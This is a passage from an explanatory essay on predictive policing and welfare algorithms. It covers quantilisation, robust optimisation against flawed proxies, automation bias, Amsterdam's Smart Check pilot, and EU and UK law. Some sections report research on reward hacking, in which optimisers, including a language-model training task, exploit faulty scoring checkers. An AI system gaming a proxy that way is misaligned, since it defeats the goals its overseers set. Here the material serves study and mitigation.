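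Random checks help against noisy scores and feedback loops. They also make evasion harder, because a café owner who declares just enough to avoid being flagged by the tax office's rule may still face an audit.

The burden falls on the other 970 people, who did nothing wrong and had no warning signs on file. Random checks also work poorly for rare harms. In one study, even the boxes that PredPol selected had only about one serious crime per 100 boxes per shift, so a force would need a huge number of random patrols to learn much about robbery. Reweighting the incidents that officers discover requires fewer extra patrols, but it provides no information about places officers never visit. For crimes with victims, a survey can provide a random sample without police stopping or searching anyone.

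### Choosing at random among the better options

*Quantilisation* limits optimisation pressure directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts with a range of possible actions, which might be weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks the actions by score, keeps a top fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

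Suppose a police force has 1,000 patrol plans of the kind its own planners might draw up, and software scores each by how much it should reduce recorded burglary. Five plans score very high because they would frighten victims out of reporting. Each prevents no burglaries and does as much harm as 100 burglaries a year. Good plans prevent 10 burglaries a year on average, but those in the top 100 prevent 20, and those in the top 10 prevent 30. In the worst case, the five harmful plans have the five highest scores.

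| The force picks at random from | Chance of a harmful plan | Burglaries prevented, on average | Harm done, on average | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 0.5% | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| The top 100 | 5% | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| The top 10 | 50% | 15 | 50 | −35 |
| The top plan only | 100% | 0 | 100 | −100 |

Taylor proved that a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the original range, because it picks any given action at most 1/q times as often. Choosing from the top 10% (q = 0.1) can therefore multiply the expected harm by at most 10, as it does in the table.

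The guarantee is relative to the harm done by the force's usual patrols. If they already do a lot of harm, a limit of ten times that amount offers little protection. Repeated choices also add risk. A force that picked a new plan at random from the top 100 every month would be more likely than not to use a harmful one within 14 months. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the method risky because tightening q seems to improve performance until the method fails, possibly without warning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows that random choice among high scorers works well when few of the options have falsely high scores, but an agency would rarely know whether that was true.

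Quantilisation also wastes good information when errors are mild. On the watch list with bell-curve noise, the 1,000 highest scorers had an average danger of 69. If the force drew 1,000 names at random from the top 10,000, the average would be only 62. Two people with the same score would be treated differently by lottery, which some would consider unfair.

Nobody seems to have tried quantilisation in policing, but Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested a related method on a simulated robot arm. At each step a control program proposed 75 movements, and a checker with deliberate errors scored them. When the checker exaggerated how strongly the arm would respond, always taking the top-scoring movement completed the task safely in 47.8% of runs. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring movements more likely to be chosen, raised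 this to 52.2% and cut safety violations from 9.5% of runs to 7.2%. When the checker instead misjudged where objects were, random choice raised safe completion only from 44.5% to 45.8%. The figures for random choice are the best from several degrees of randomness, so they probably overstate the benefit a little, and no single degree was best for every kind of error.

### Planning for the worst plausible measure

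An agency that doubts its measure can also judge each option by several measures and choose the one whose worst result is best. Suppose patrol plan A would reduce burglary by 20% according to police records but by only 2% according to a victim survey, while plan B would reduce it by 14% and 10%, respectively. A's worst result is 2% and B's is 10%, so the agency chooses B. If the police records were right, it has given up six percentage points of burglary reduction. If both measures share the same fault, the comparison doesn't help.

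Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply this idea to a whole set of possible goals. The designers supply a proxy, an existing policy (a way of behaving that they already have), and an estimate, r, of how well the proxy correlates with the real goal under that policy. The method considers every goal that would have this correlation with the proxy, and trains a program to do as well as possible on the least favourable one. Liu and colleagues proved that

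improvement in the goal ≥ r·P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the new program's average proxy score and χ² measures how differently it behaves from the existing policy. Both the goal and the proxy are in standard deviations from the existing policy's average. With r = 0.6 and P = 1, a program with χ² = 1.25 is certain to improve the goal by at least 0.2. A program with the same proxy score but χ² = 2 could make things worse by 0.2, because it has moved further from the behaviour for which anyone knows the correlation. The method is therefore aimed mainly at extremal failures.

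Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that also penalises departures from the existing policy. In the table, higher numbers are better.

| Simulated task | Real goal, earlier method | Real goal, new method | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
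| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Training a language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method had a better worst case than the earlier method in all five tasks but scored lower on the real goal in three. The comparison on the real goal is somewhat unfair to the new method, because the earlier method's settings were the ones that scored best on that goal, which designers normally can't observe. The enormous negative numbers come from hypothetical goals and were not observed in the simulations.

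A bad estimate of r can make the new method perform worse than the existing policy. In the tomato task, the existing policy scored 6.0 on the task's original scale. The new method scored 8.2 with r set to 0.4, but only 0.2 with r set to 0.7. A police force that cannot observe real danger has no reliable way to choose r. It could still use the simpler version, with a few measures from different sources.

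### Human review and automation bias

A human reviewer can catch individual errors before they hurt anyone, as Australian compliance officers did before Robodebt removed them from the process. Review is less useful when reviewers simply accept the machine's output, a habit known as *automation bias*. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies, mostly from medicine, and found that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

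Experiments on government decisions are more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three from the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This doesn't show that they would catch the algorithm's mistakes, since they may defer too much to experts as well. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a national scandal over a biased benefits algorithm had just made them wary.

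Reviewers need information that the software lacks. Khattar and colleagues tested a filter that rejected any movement the faulty checker predicted would be unsafe. As the number of proposed movements rose from 5 to 75, unsafe choices that passed the filter rose from 95 to 161, because the filter relied on the same faulty predictions. An officer who sees only the data behind a risk score is in a similar position.

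Joh described another gap, which she called the "handoff problem". An officer who has seen many predictions for one neighbourhood may start concentrating on it without any new prediction. No reviewer would examine that decision, because the software did not make it. Review also takes time, and staff who don't have enough may stop checking, as the social worker in Bristol largely did with 30 names.

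### Notice, appeal, expiry and switching off

People who know software has singled them out can point out mistakes that officials would otherwise miss. *Predictive policing*, a campaign page by the British human rights group Liberty, calls for anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision to be told about it and given enough information to challenge it. That information would have helped many Robodebt recipients challenge the income averaging.

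Appeals work less well when the harm is spread across many people. Someone who waits longer for the police because every car is answering gunshot alerts receives no letter and has no decision to appeal against. The number of successful appeals also undercounts errors, because many people never open the letter or find the process too daunting. Explaining a rule in detail can help evaders get round it. That is a reason to withhold the exact cut-off for a tax audit, but a weak reason to withhold the evidence from somebody who already faces a penalty.

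Expiry dates limit drift because officials must actively decide to keep a system. Chicago's gunshot-detection contract had an expiry date, but the argument over whether the system worked continued after that date. An expiry clause would be more useful if it specified in advance what would be measured and what results were required for renewal. The risk is that a good system lapses because its evaluation, like the Shreveport trial, was too small to detect a realistic benefit.

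Switching a system off requires someone with the authority to do it and a working alternative. An agency that has dismissed the staff who used to do the job may be unable to switch the system off. Shutdowns should also be public. Bristol dropped its child-exploitation scores quietly, according to Liberty, so other councils could not learn from the failure.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam combined several of these safeguards in Smart Check, a program for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results. When the city began designing the program in 2019, caseworkers screened every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could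 demand bank records or visit people at home. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted software to do the first screening so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. They also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. However, the training data covered only people the city had already investigated, and more than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A random sample of applications would have given the developers more representative data, but this would have meant investigating people without any reason for suspicion.

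The city then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among people who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
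| Share wrongly flagged, among people it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by the last measure. The two measures conflict because about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the underlying data counted as worth investigating. The city could wrongly flag fewer non-Dutch people by requiring a higher score to flag them, but its flags would then be right even more often for that group, which would widen the gap in the last row.

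In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that merited investigation counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one, and the adjustment was reversed for other cases. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

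In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, describes how one employee confirmed that a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff also received training and written instructions to guard against automation bias, but the entry doesn't report how often they overruled the model.

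The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that merited investigation. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, probably because applications that merited investigation were so common in the training data. Raising the cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but might not have fixed the reversed bias.

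Some of that reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of women and 12.3% of men, so that it wrongly flagged women 22% more often. With 800 people in each group, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 1.7 percentage points, so a gap of 2.7 points would be weak evidence of bias. The city's fairness measure was also a proxy, and improving it for nationality did not make the model fair in other ways. Among applicants who did not merit investigation, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap, which the city had not checked for.

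In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Smart Check failed, but the pilot worked as a test. The city measured the right things, found the problem after 1,600 applications and, unlike Australia with Robodebt, stopped at that point.

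### The law in the EU and Britain

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment of whether somebody was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Because the ban concerns predictions about individuals, it generally doesn't cover patrol maps like PredPol's, or tools that look for suspicious company transactions or likely smuggling routes without profiling anyone.

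The word "solely" narrows the ban. A watch list based only on people's ages, addresses and friends would be hard to defend, but a score that also used evidence from a current investigation might be legal. The Act classes other tools that assess a person's risk of offending as high-risk, which means they are allowed but must meet requirements such as human oversight. The high-risk class also includes software that helps public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so it would probably have covered Smart Check.

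The EU Act does not govern British police, and Statewatch's *England and Wales* reports that no law there deals specifically with police use of AI, though general laws on data protection, equality and human rights apply. An academic project found at least 27 AI tools in use by police and other criminal justice agencies, and another 27 that had been trialled. One tool, in West Yorkshire, scores how likely individuals are to reoffend. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance technology, found no evidence that forces follow the national model for deciding what technology to buy.

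In 2026 the British government created a National Centre for AI in Policing, known as Police.AI. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, puts the centre's budget at £125 million. The commentary predicts that central buying will lower prices and give forces more equal access, but warns that it also concentrates risk. It also describes a conflict between the government's plans to cut police paperwork and the need for good data, because the software will have less to learn from if officers record less.

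The government also plans a national register of police AI tools, but according to Statewatch it will apparently not be compulsory and may leave out information on commercial or security grounds. Liberty wants Police.AI to become an independent regulator with legal powers to enforce testing and transparency. That would be difficult while the same body also helps forces adopt the tools. The head of the College of Policing has said it must test them "with rigorous evaluation, and then spread them like wildfire through policing". An organisation judged by how many tools it spreads has a reason to make the tests easy.

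### Abolition, reform and the human alternative

Some critics think no safeguard can justify these systems. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, objected to using data on past behaviour to judge what people will do next. He also asked why the city didn't build software to find people who had not claimed benefits they were entitled to. The city's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, said in 2022 that the Smart Check experiment should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

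Jumana Musa, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, argued at the US National Academies workshop that predictive policing takes money from social services and community safety programmes. This objection applies even if the software is accurate, because street lighting or youth work might prevent more crime for the same money. But abolishing predictive policing doesn't guarantee that the money will go to those things.

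Reformers want to keep the useful tools but make agencies prove that the tools work. Redmiles called for external audits and public reports of incidents, and the data ethicist Renée Cummings suggested an oversight body like the US Food and Drug Administration. Nancy La Vigne described a project in Newark, New Jersey, that used maps of gun violence to start a discussion with residents. They traced some of the violence to areas around corner shops and installed lighting, and certain violent crimes fell. The account includes no comparison area, so the lighting may not have caused the fall, but the project shows that a forecast need not lead to more patrols.

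Audits have limits too. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, of Eindhoven University of Technology, says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Each test therefore puts people at risk of discrimination, unless the results have no consequences for them, as in Amsterdam's first trial.

Another reply to abolitionists is that people have the same faults. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had already found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated, but did not think this justified adding another system that might also discriminate.

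People are not clearly better at prediction either. A 2020 study by Lin and colleagues, which Redmiles cited at the workshop, found that lay people were about as accurate as an algorithm at predicting reoffending under some conditions. Algorithms did better in several other datasets, especially when people received no feedback on their answers, which is how police and caseworkers often work.

The comparison with people is a good reason not to assume human decisions are fair, but it doesn't account for scale. A prejudiced caseworker affects the people whose cases they handle, while a bad rule in software can affect everyone in the country within weeks. But engineers can rerun software on old cases to look for bias, which is much harder to do with a caseworker. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to replace them. The city promised a full report on human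 bias in its welfare system, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.
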